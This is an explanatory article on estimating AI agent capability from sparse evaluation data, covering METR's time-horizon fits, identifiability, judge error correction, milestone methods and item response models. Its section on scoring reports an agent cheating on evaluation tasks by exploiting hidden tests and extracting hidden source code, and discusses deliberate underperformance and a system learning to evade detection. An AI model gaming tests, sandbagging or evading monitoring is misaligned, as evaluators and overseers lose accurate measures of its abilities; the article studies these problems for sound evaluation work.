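# Estimating AI capability from few evaluation runs: when different statistical assumptions fit the same data

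## What the results show and what the statistical model adds

An AI evaluation tests an AI system on a fixed set of tasks. When the tasks require action, such as repairing a program or training a small classifier, evaluators test an *agent*, which is an AI system together with the software that lets it run commands, open files and submit an answer. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a *transcript* is the full record of that attempt. Evaluators score each run as a pass or a failure and record the results in a table.

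People who commission such a table usually want to know how capable the agent is, which the table doesn't show directly. To estimate this, an analyst assumes a *statistical model*, a set of equations that give the probability of each possible result in terms of a few unknown numbers, called parameters. The analyst then looks for the parameter values that best fit the table. This becomes difficult when several equations, or several sets of values in one equation, fit the table about equally well but imply different capabilities. The problem is worst in a *sparse evaluation*, which has few runs or tasks for the number of parameters, or few in the range that determines the answer.

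The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the *50% time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which its predicted success rate is 50%. The paper used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It used this version for the horizons it published from early 2026 up to Claude Mythos Preview in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

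### From a task to a stated capability

One of the original tasks, munge_data, gives the agent records in one file format and examples of the same kind of records in another. The agent must work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. The task's human time is 56 minutes. METR measures human time by paying skilled professionals to attempt a task, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. Even before any agent starts work, the analysis assumes that human time can stand in for difficulty, and it treats that time as exact.

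Next the agent attempts the task, about eight times in the original study (METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now gives six). The analysis treats these runs as repeated draws of one chance event. If five of the eight scripts convert the records correctly, an automatic scorer marks those five as passes and the other three as failures. On tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, so a near miss and an empty file both count as zero. This scoring assumes that a pass means the agent did the work.

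That score of five out of eight makes one row of the table. METR fits a falling curve to all the rows and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from early 2025, that length was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay that objects to large inferences from just 14 tasks, compares this figure with the raw scores. The agent passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The 59-minute figure is calculated from the scores and an assumption that success declines smoothly with task length. Under that assumption, the failures at two to four hours lower the predicted success rate for shorter tasks.

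The last step, from "59 minutes on this suite" to "this agent can do about an hour of software work", assumes that the suite resembles the work in question. Even on the suite, a horizon is an average over tasks of a given length, which may differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

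### The logistic curve

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the rule as an equation:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is a task's human time, p is the predicted probability that a run succeeds, and log is the natural logarithm. Each agent has its own h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast predicted success falls as tasks get longer.

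The odds of success, p/(1 − p), take a simpler form, (h/t)^β. The 80% horizon follows directly. A success rate of 0.8 means odds of 4, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

Doubling t lowers the logarithm of the odds by β ln 2, whatever the starting length. This slope per doubling is often easier to think about than β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope per doubling of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, which corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in the notation used here (in that paper, β is the slope per doubling). With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues observed.

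METR chooses the h and β that maximize the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed results as a function of the parameter values. If runs are independent, a task with five passes in eight runs contributes p⁵(1 − p)³, and the likelihood of the whole table is the product of such terms. METR modifies this slightly by using each task's pass rate, so that extra runs on a task carry no extra weight, and by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, a group of similar tasks. A family of sixteen therefore counts as four tasks.

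### Many runs, few of them near the horizon

METR estimates two numbers for each agent from about 1,800 results, with eight runs on each of 228 tasks. Many of these results are redundant, because the tasks belong to only 79 families and runs on the same task tend to agree. After an agent has failed a task four times, for example, a fifth failure adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent given the fitted curve.

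The lengths of the tasks also matter. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31. No task takes more than 30 hours. In March 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is only 1.3 doublings short of 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, predicted success at 30 hours would still be 31%, so most of the lower half of the curve lies beyond the longest task. Hundreds of runs on one-minute tasks cannot show what happens there unless the analyst already trusts the shape of the curve. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

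### Four ways to be wrong

*Sampling error*, the familiar kind, arises because a suite contains only some of the tasks that could be written. Suppose an agent would always pass half of all possible two-hour tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass rate on a suite of sixteen would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and another sixteen tasks could easily give 40% or 60%. More tasks reduce the error. When METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper limit of its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

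Other uncertainty remains however large the sample grows. Economists met this problem early, because market prices and quantities reflect supply and demand together. Without further assumptions, the two curves can't be separated, however many sales are observed. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950), Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl distinguished this problem from ordinary statistical inference by asking what an investigator could learn from the exact probability distribution of the observations, before considering the limits of a finite sample. Thomas Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) developed the idea for statistical models with a fixed number of parameters. It linked local identifiability to the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around a set of parameter values.

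Two sets of parameter values, or two whole statistical models, are *observationally equivalent* if they assign the same probabilities to everything the evaluation can record. A parameter is *identifiable* if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. If it is not identifiable, the problem is called *structural non-identifiability*, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not resolve it.

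Suppose a suite contains only one-hour tasks and an agent passes 80% of them. Its 80% horizon is then one hour, but its 50% horizon depends on the slope, which cannot be estimated from tasks of a single length. The 50% horizon is 5 hours if the slope is 0.6 per doubling and 2.2 hours if it is 1.2. More one-hour tasks, however many, would make the 80% figure more precise but would not help determine the slope. METR had a similar problem when it applied its method to other benchmarks. Where it had only an agent's overall score, it could not estimate both the horizon and the slope, so it used the slope of 0.6 from its own suite.

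Some structural failures are harmless. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a difficulty score for each task from the agents' results. Stretching or shifting the whole difficulty scale leaves every predicted success rate unchanged, as long as the other parameters are adjusted to match. They fix the scale by convention, and this choice does not affect the time horizons.

Suppose we add four independent two-hour tasks, one run each, to the one-hour suite, and the agent passes three. Two task lengths are enough in principle to recover the slope, but four results barely constrain it. If the one-hour success rate is held at 80%, a slope of 1.2 per doubling predicts 55% success at two hours and gives three passes out of four a probability of 0.30. A slope of 0.3 predicts 75% success and gives the same result a probability of 0.42. The likelihoods differ by a factor of only 1.4, too little to choose between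 the slopes, yet the implied 50% horizons are 2.2 hours and 25 hours. This is *practical non-identifiability*: the parameter is recoverable in principle, but the available data leave it nearly unconstrained in some direction. More tasks of the same two lengths would fix this, whereas more one-hour tasks could not fix the original suite. Adding four-hour and eight-hour tasks would fix it faster.

*Misspecification* means that the assumed statistical model does not contain the process that produced the data. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet agents sometimes fail those too. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 where the curve predicts 99.9% success, but by only 0.7 where it predicts 50%. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, and for an agent whose horizon is near the longest tasks in the suite, a flatter curve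 crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. More runs would not correct this distortion, because the fit would converge on the best available curve of the wrong shape.

### What a confidence interval covers

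METR computes its 95% intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and fits the curve to the redrawn data. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Every repetition uses the same equation, human times and pass marks, so the spread measures sampling error, which is how far the answer depends on which tasks and runs were in the data.

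The bootstrap interval also reflects some practical non-identifiability, because a poorly constrained slope varies widely from one redrawn suite to the next. On the original suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Writing for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors said that those error bars should be taken at face value and that the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. But a bootstrap can only reuse existing tasks, so no redrawn suite contains a 60-hour task. An interval can look narrow because the assumed curve takes the place of data from the missing tasks.

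An interval can leave out all the uncertainty caused by structural non-identifiability. If an AI passes 800 of 1,000 independent one-hour tasks, with one run per task, and the slope is fixed at 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon is about 4.2 to 6.0 hours. A slope of 1.2 fits the data equally well but gives a horizon of 2.2 hours, well outside that interval.

The evidence on misspecification from METR's data is mixed. METR tried a range of reasonable analysis choices, including alternative curves, and found that the results for recent agents generally stayed inside the published intervals. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals are wide due to the small number of tasks, and they would narrow as the suite grew even if the curve were wrong. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty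 for AI systems. For weaker agents, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and found intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

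## Turning transcripts into data: what counts as success

Evaluators make their first modelling choice before they fit any curve, when they decide what counts as a pass. That choice determines what the later estimates describe. In June 2026, it alone moved one estimated 50% time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a task has a success probability only for a particular agent configuration and a particular grader, so changing the grader can change the probability.

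### Runs in which the agent cheated

In the June case, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than in any public system it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a system raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the agent included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

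Under METR's standard rule, such runs count as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives an estimate of more than 270 hours. Dropping them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The three rules can give different pass rates for the same runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It passes three runs and fails three without cheating, and it gets past the scorer by cheating in the other four. Its pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four runs are left out. The 30% figure is the rate at which the agent completes the task within the rules. It depends on how often the agent cheats as well as on its ability, so instructions that discouraged cheating might raise it even if the agent's ability stayed the same. The 70% figure is the rate at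 which the agent gets past this scorer by any means, and it would fall if someone fixed the scorer's bugs. The 50% figure is the success rate among the six runs in which the agent didn't cheat.

A person asking about ability usually wants a fourth number: how often the agent would pass if cheating were impossible. That depends on how the four cheating runs would otherwise have ended. Counting them as failures assumes that all four would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that all would have passed. Dropping them assumes that they would have gone about as well as the honest runs, which gives a pass rate of 50%. That is too high if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are then the ones that were going well. Without further assumptions, the ten results put the honest pass rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. More runs of the same kind would make those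 two limits more precise but would not close the gap between them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. This helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are also far longer than the suite's longest task, which takes 30 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate is too high if METR missed cheating on long tasks, and too low if the agent could have solved those tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, because they depend heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. It adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often an agent cheats.

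METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Errors by the judge

Judgements about which runs involved cheating can be wrong. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. They can correct false alarms, but a passing run with unflagged cheating still counts as a success.

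The same problem arises wherever a judge, human or automatic, decides whether a run succeeded. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge passes a run that truly succeeded, and *specificity* is the probability that it fails a run that truly failed. The observed pass rate mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

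Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI judges. The correction is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to one. The judge then passes good and bad runs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which runs succeeded.

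Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's runs. The table gives the true success rate for three possible judges. The last column shows how each judge would distort a time horizon if the true slope were 0.6 per doubling of task length.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate when the judge passes 60% | Task length at which the judge passes 50%, as a multiple of the true horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
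| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 6.4 |

The judge in the bottom row passes 40% of failed runs, however long the task is. Its pass rate therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and reaches 50% only at tasks more than six times as long as the true horizon. The pass rate alone does not determine which row applies, because it depends on three unknown numbers. This problem is called structural non-identifiability, and scoring another thousand runs with the same judge would not solve it.

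People can estimate the judge's specificity and sensitivity by reading a subsample of the transcripts, establishing what happened in each run, and comparing their findings with the judge's verdicts. Of 50 runs that truly failed, a judge with specificity 0.9 would pass about 5, and one with specificity 0.6 would pass about 20. The sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes.

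The checked sample has its own sampling error, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes in the final interval. Suppose the number of judged runs is unlimited and people have checked 50 true successes and 50 true failures. Before small-sample adjustments, the paper's formula gives a true rate of 0.63 plus or minus 0.08 for the judge in the top row and 0.33 plus or minus 0.15 for the one in the bottom row. A weaker judge gives a wider interval because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is smaller when the judge is less accurate.

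Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on 1,000 test results, with 200 hand-checked examples. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's false passes and false failures nearly cancelled. Intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained the true rate about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, however, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, none of the seven AI judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain average of the human labels. For an evaluation with only a few dozen long runs, it may be best to have people read every transcript.

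Very small human-checked samples can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper also warns that its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it. Reviewers should label examples without seeing the judge's verdict.

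Reviewers who read only the runs that the judge passed can learn how many passes are false, but not how many good runs the judge failed. If they read random samples of both passes and failures, they can estimate the true success rate. Suppose the judge passes 60% of runs, and reviewers find that 90% of the sampled passes and 20% of the sampled failures were real successes. The estimated success rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

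A judge's error rates, measured on one set of items, may not hold for items of a different kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on a checked set, then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs were of a kind absent from the checked set, and the paper describes the transfer to them as plausible but untested.

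*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of such a transfer failing badly. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One AI judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both systems with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each system gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. When estimating a time horizon, a judge checked on last year's agents may therefore need checking again on this year's, especially if the new agents fail in less obvious ways.

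Human checks are still needed when several AI judges agree. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) discarded scoring criteria on which AI judges tended to disagree. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.60 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they note that judges can apply a criterion consistently even if an expert does not endorse it.

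### Failing without trying

Even a perfectly scored failure has more than one explanation. The agent may lack the ability, or it may have refused, stopped early or underperformed on purpose. If a run without a serious attempt always fails, then

success rate = P(tries) × P(can),

where P(can) is the success rate among serious attempts. A 30% success rate could mean that the agent always tries and succeeds 30% of the time. It could also mean that it tries in half of its runs and succeeds in 60% of those, or that it tries in 30% and never fails. Since neither probability can exceed one, P(can) lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1, and passes and failures alone cannot narrow this range. If the 30% came from one-hour tasks and the slope were 0.6 per doubling, the first explanation would put the 50% horizon at 23 minutes and the second at 96 minutes. The third would set no upper limit.

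Better elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out an agent's best performance, can raise the lower end of the range. METR does this on a small development set, where it chooses the agent software and fixes spurious failures before moving to a separate test set. It also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, the units of text that an AI system reads and writes. If a better prompt raised the success rate from 30% to 55%, P(can) would be at least 0.55, whatever had caused the earlier failures.

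A prompt that leaves the rate at 30% is much weaker evidence, because the agent may be holding back under both prompts. Evaluators could first try the prompt on an agent that they had trained to underperform and whose real ability they knew. If the prompt restored that agent's performance, its failure to raise the rate of the agent under test would be stronger evidence that the agent under test was not holding back.

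Lowering the upper end requires evidence that the agent tried. If at least 80% of the runs were serious attempts, P(can) is at most 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. But serious attempts are hard to recognise. The benchmark *SkillHorizon* (2026) recorded how 5,250 runs on long tasks ended: 2,424 succeeded, 169 failed after exhausting their budget, and 2,657 failed for other reasons with budget left. P(can) across the whole set would be 46% if every failure with budget left were a serious attempt, and 93% if none were. An agent may stop early because it has given up or because it wrongly believes it has finished, and we can't tell which from the unspent budget.

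Evaluators can use transcripts to separate two factors in success when they can observe one of them directly. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) splits success into the probability that a run contains a correct solution and the probability that the agent submits it once it exists. Both factors are identifiable because a grader can label the intermediate solutions, but effort can't be checked against an answer key in this way. Suppose an agent produces correct answers in 70% of runs but submits them in only 30%. Its main weakness is in recognising which of its solutions are correct, and a better way of choosing among them could raise its score to as much as 70%.

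Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect, because an agent could produce a transcript that looks like honest work. A transcript with no sign of holding back is good evidence of effort only to the extent that holding back would be visible in it. Human labels of effort therefore have unknown sensitivity and specificity, and a second reader might be fooled in the same way as the first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the system reasons before it acts, and METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious problems. It added that much cleaner behaviour in a future system could be concerning, since the system might have learned to evade detection.

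### Multiplying milestones

Agents often fail every run of a long task, and a row of zeros gives little idea of how close they came. Evaluators can give partial credit for subgoals, but an agent can earn a high partial score while completing few tasks. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark based on the video game League of Legends, agents met 55.5% of the subgoals in tasks about developing a character but completed only 23.5% of the tasks. In tasks about maintaining health, mana or survival, they met 27.0% of the subgoals and completed none of the tasks. Some subgoals only require the agent to preserve a condition, such as leaving an ability unlearned, so an idle agent could meet them.

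The milestone method estimates an end-to-end success rate from partial results. Evaluators divide a task into stages and prepare a starting state for each one, as if the agent had completed the earlier stages. They run the agent several times from each state and multiply the stages' success rates. If the agent passes each of four stages 70% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the task is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

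Multiplying the stage probabilities is exact if each is the probability of passing a stage *given success at all the earlier ones*. (One minus that probability is the hazard at that stage.) Multiplying overall success rates instead requires the stages to be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that without independence, the probability of passing two stages with overall success rates p₁ and p₂ can lie anywhere from max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) to min(p₁, p₂). For example, two rates of 50% multiply to 25%, but the true figure is 50% if the same runs pass both stages, and zero if every run that passes one fails the other.

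A prepared state gives the right conditional probability only if the agent performs as well from there as from the states it reaches by itself. After two hours of its own work, an agent may face disordered files and earlier mistakes that the prepared state lacks, which makes the product of the probabilities too high. The product is too low if the agent benefits from having chosen its own approach, or if it can finish by a route that skips a milestone.

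In 2024 Phuong and colleagues applied the method to tasks related to self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits their results on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Two Gemini systems each failed all ten runs at every stage, a total of forty failures per system. With a uniform prior on each stage's success rate (every value equally likely before the data), the upper limit on the probability of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures on the complete task, analysed the same way, would have given a limit of about 1 in 12. Both analyses use forty failures, so most of the apparent certainty comes from multiplying the stages' success rates together.

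Højmark and colleagues tested milestone-based estimates later in 2024 and reported that they can understate end-to-end success rates. Underestimation is the worse error when an evaluation is meant to rule out a dangerous capability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites this finding when it reanalyses the forty failures. Its own calculation holds only if the stage probabilities measured from prepared states also apply in deployment, and the paper says those states may not represent the ones an agent reaches alone. It also notes that Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee for repeated attempts. At 1 in 2,700 per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 31% chance of at least one success.

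### Capability from tasks that every system passes

At the other extreme, the strongest AI systems pass nearly every task, so their scores no longer distinguish them and the benchmark has *saturated*. Their transcripts may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict performance on harder ones.

The study recreated saturation from past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It grouped AI systems by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference systems all solved it. The prediction methods saw only correct transcripts from up to 100 such tasks, and they had to predict each new system's ability on the remaining tasks. The study estimated that ability with an item response model, which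 explains success by a system's ability and a task's difficulty. The main test covered 16 new systems from late 2025 and early 2026, with seven or eight reference systems for each period.

The most accurate method was pairwise judging. An AI judge reads two correct transcripts of the same task, in both orders, and picks the one that it thinks came from the more capable system. Comparisons between reference systems, whose abilities are known, show how the judge's preferences relate to differences in ability:

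log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = k × (ability of A − ability of B).

After estimating k, the analyst can estimate a new system's ability from how often the judge prefers it to each reference system. For example, if k is 1 and the judge prefers the new system 73% of the time, its estimated ability is about one unit higher than the reference's. The method averages these estimates and moves the result somewhat towards the reference group's mean.

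Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave each new system the mean ability of the reference group. The alternatives had larger errors, at 0.86 for simple features such as transcript length and 1.01 each for numerical representations of the text and scores for single transcripts. Pairwise judging did best in coding, where its error was 0.14 against a baseline of 2.14, and in cybersecurity, where it was 0.26 against 1.39. In science and mathematics its average error was also lower than the baseline's, but the improvement was not significant on the study's main test, which also accounted for each method's uncertainty.

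These improvements are large, but the baseline is easy to beat. New systems are usually stronger than the previous half-year's average, so a method can gain a lot just by predicting that they are better. Telling new systems apart is harder. For early 2026, the squared error in coding was 0.11, a typical miss of about 0.33 units, while the eight systems in that group spanned only about one unit of ability.

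The predictions assume that the judge's preferences track ability in new systems as they did in the reference systems. One worked example gives some reason to doubt this. Two systems had answered a physics question correctly, and the judge twice preferred the transcript with the more detailed derivation, even though that derivation contained an error. More transcripts would not average out such a bias, and in some settings the study's predictions got worse with more tasks.

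The method also relies on the item response model for the reference systems' abilities. The study estimated task difficulties from the results of all its systems, including later ones that an evaluator working at the time would not have had. An evaluator whose hardest tasks had really saturated would also have nothing left to check the prediction against.

The method failed on the first reasoning systems, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. When the study used systems from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of those released in early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning systems and 6.20 for the five reasoning systems. The judge underestimated the reasoning systems by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and hiding their reasoning text reduced the squared error only to 3.37. None of the reference systems was a reasoning system, so it was impossible to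 detect this problem from the calibration data.

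## Checking on paper whether the parameters can be recovered

Before fitting a statistical model to the scores, an analyst should check whether the results could ever determine its parameters. The check needs only the equations and a list of which agents attempt which tasks, so an evaluator can do it before paying for a single run. It has four steps:

1. Write the probability of every result that the evaluation can record, in terms of the parameters.
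2. Look for changes to the parameters that leave all these probabilities the same.
3. Add constraints that rule such changes out, and work out whether the choice of constraint affects the number to be reported.
4. Use the rank of the information matrix to confirm that no other such changes remain.

The rank counts the independent directions in which a small change to the parameters alters the probabilities. If it equals the number of free parameters, no other nearby parameter values give the same probabilities. If it is lower, step 2 usually missed a change to the parameters that leaves the probabilities the same.

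The check is easier when results are pass/fail and the curve is logistic. A probability and its log-odds determine each other, so the analyst can write out the log-odds for each agent-task pair and differentiate them with respect to each parameter. The table of these derivatives has the same rank as the information matrix.

### Shift and scale in item response models

The simplest item response model gives agent i an ability θᵢ and task j a difficulty bⱼ:

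log-odds of success = θᵢ − bⱼ.

Adding 1 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves the log-odds of success unchanged. With two agents and two tasks, there are four parameters and four log-odds: θ₁ − b₁, θ₁ − b₂, θ₂ − b₁ and θ₂ − b₂. The last equals the second plus the third minus the first, so only three are independent (the rank is three). Setting θ₁ to zero leaves three parameters, all of which can be recovered from the log-odds.

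This assumes that the agents share tasks. If older agents attempt only old tasks and newer agents only new ones, each group has its own free shift, and we can't tell which group is more able, however many runs we have. An agent that attempted both sets of tasks would put the two groups on a common scale.

The two-parameter model also gives each task a slope aⱼ, often called its discrimination:

log-odds of success = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ).

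The shift is still free, and now the scale is too, because doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty leaves all the log-odds unchanged. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, prove that nothing else is free, provided that no slope is zero and the abilities are not all equal. With N agents and M tasks, there are 2M + N parameters. Setting one ability to zero removes the shift, and the information matrix then has rank 2M + N − 2, one less than the number of parameters left. With five agents and ten tasks, there are 25 parameters in total, and the results can determine 23.

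The proof works by finding which small parameter changes leave every log-odds unchanged. For the agent whose ability is zero, the log-odds on task j is −aⱼbⱼ, so if the slope aⱼ rises by 1%, the difficulty bⱼ must fall by 1%. For an agent of different ability, the log-odds then stays the same only if its ability also falls by 1%. Since that agent has the same ability on every task, every task's slope must rise by the same 1%, so the only possible change is the change of scale.

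Suzuki and colleagues assume a fixed set of agents and tasks, and imagine repeating the whole grid of attempts without limit. They note that educational testing usually assumes instead that the number of test-takers grows. Their setup suits AI evaluation because an evaluator can run the same agent on the same task repeatedly. Their result therefore describes what unlimited reruns could achieve.

Reruns help much less when there is only one agent. The abilities are then trivially all equal, so each task has its own free scale. If the agent's ability is set to zero, the data determine only the product aⱼbⱼ for each task, so ten tasks give ten numbers for twenty unknowns. Adding a second agent with a different ability is just enough to recover the parameters. If the two abilities are set to 0 and 1, each task's slope is the difference between the agents' log-odds on it, and the difficulty follows.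 But with only two agents, the model can't be tested, because it can fit any pair of log-odds that differ.

The rank detects only small parameter changes, so it misses that reversing the sign of every slope, ability and difficulty also leaves every log-odds the same, while turning the best agent into the worst. Requiring the slopes to be positive on average rules out this reversal.

### Guessing

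On multiple-choice tasks, an agent can pass by luck. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guess rate gⱼ, the pass rate of an agent with no ability at all:

probability of success = gⱼ + (1 − gⱼ)σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic curve.

Counting unknowns shows that a small group of agents is not enough to recover the parameters. After the shift and scale are fixed, the model has 3M + N − 2 parameters. With three agents, there are 3M + 1 parameters but only 3M probabilities, which is one too few however many tasks the agents attempt.

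A subtler problem arises if every task has the same slope. The table describes two agents and two tasks in two different ways. In both, the slopes are 1, and ability and difficulty are written as e^θ and e^b.

| | Without guessing | With guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of agent A, agent B | 3, 9 | 2, 8 |
| Difficulty of task 1, task 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Guess rate on task 1, task 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25 |
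| Agent A's pass rates | 75%, 50% | 75%, 50% |
| Agent B's pass rates | 90%, 75% | 90%, 75% |

The two descriptions give identical pass rates. The same exchange works for any number of agents and tasks if we subtract an amount from every ability, add it to every difficulty, and raise the guess rates to compensate. Unlike the shift and the scale, this exchange changes a conclusion, because agent B's ability is three times agent A's in the first description and four times in the second. If task 1 is a true-or-false question and task 2 has four options, the guess rates in the second description are exactly what chance would give, but the pass rates alone give no reason to prefer that description.

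The amount subtracted has to be smaller than the weakest agent's ability, so if one agent is very weak, only a small exchange is possible. An agent that picked answers at random would reveal the guess rates directly. When tasks have different slopes, this exchange is no longer exact, but a high guess rate can still look much like high ability. *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024) describes this as a common concern about the model and adds that estimating a task's parameters becomes a non-convex problem, so a fitting program may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

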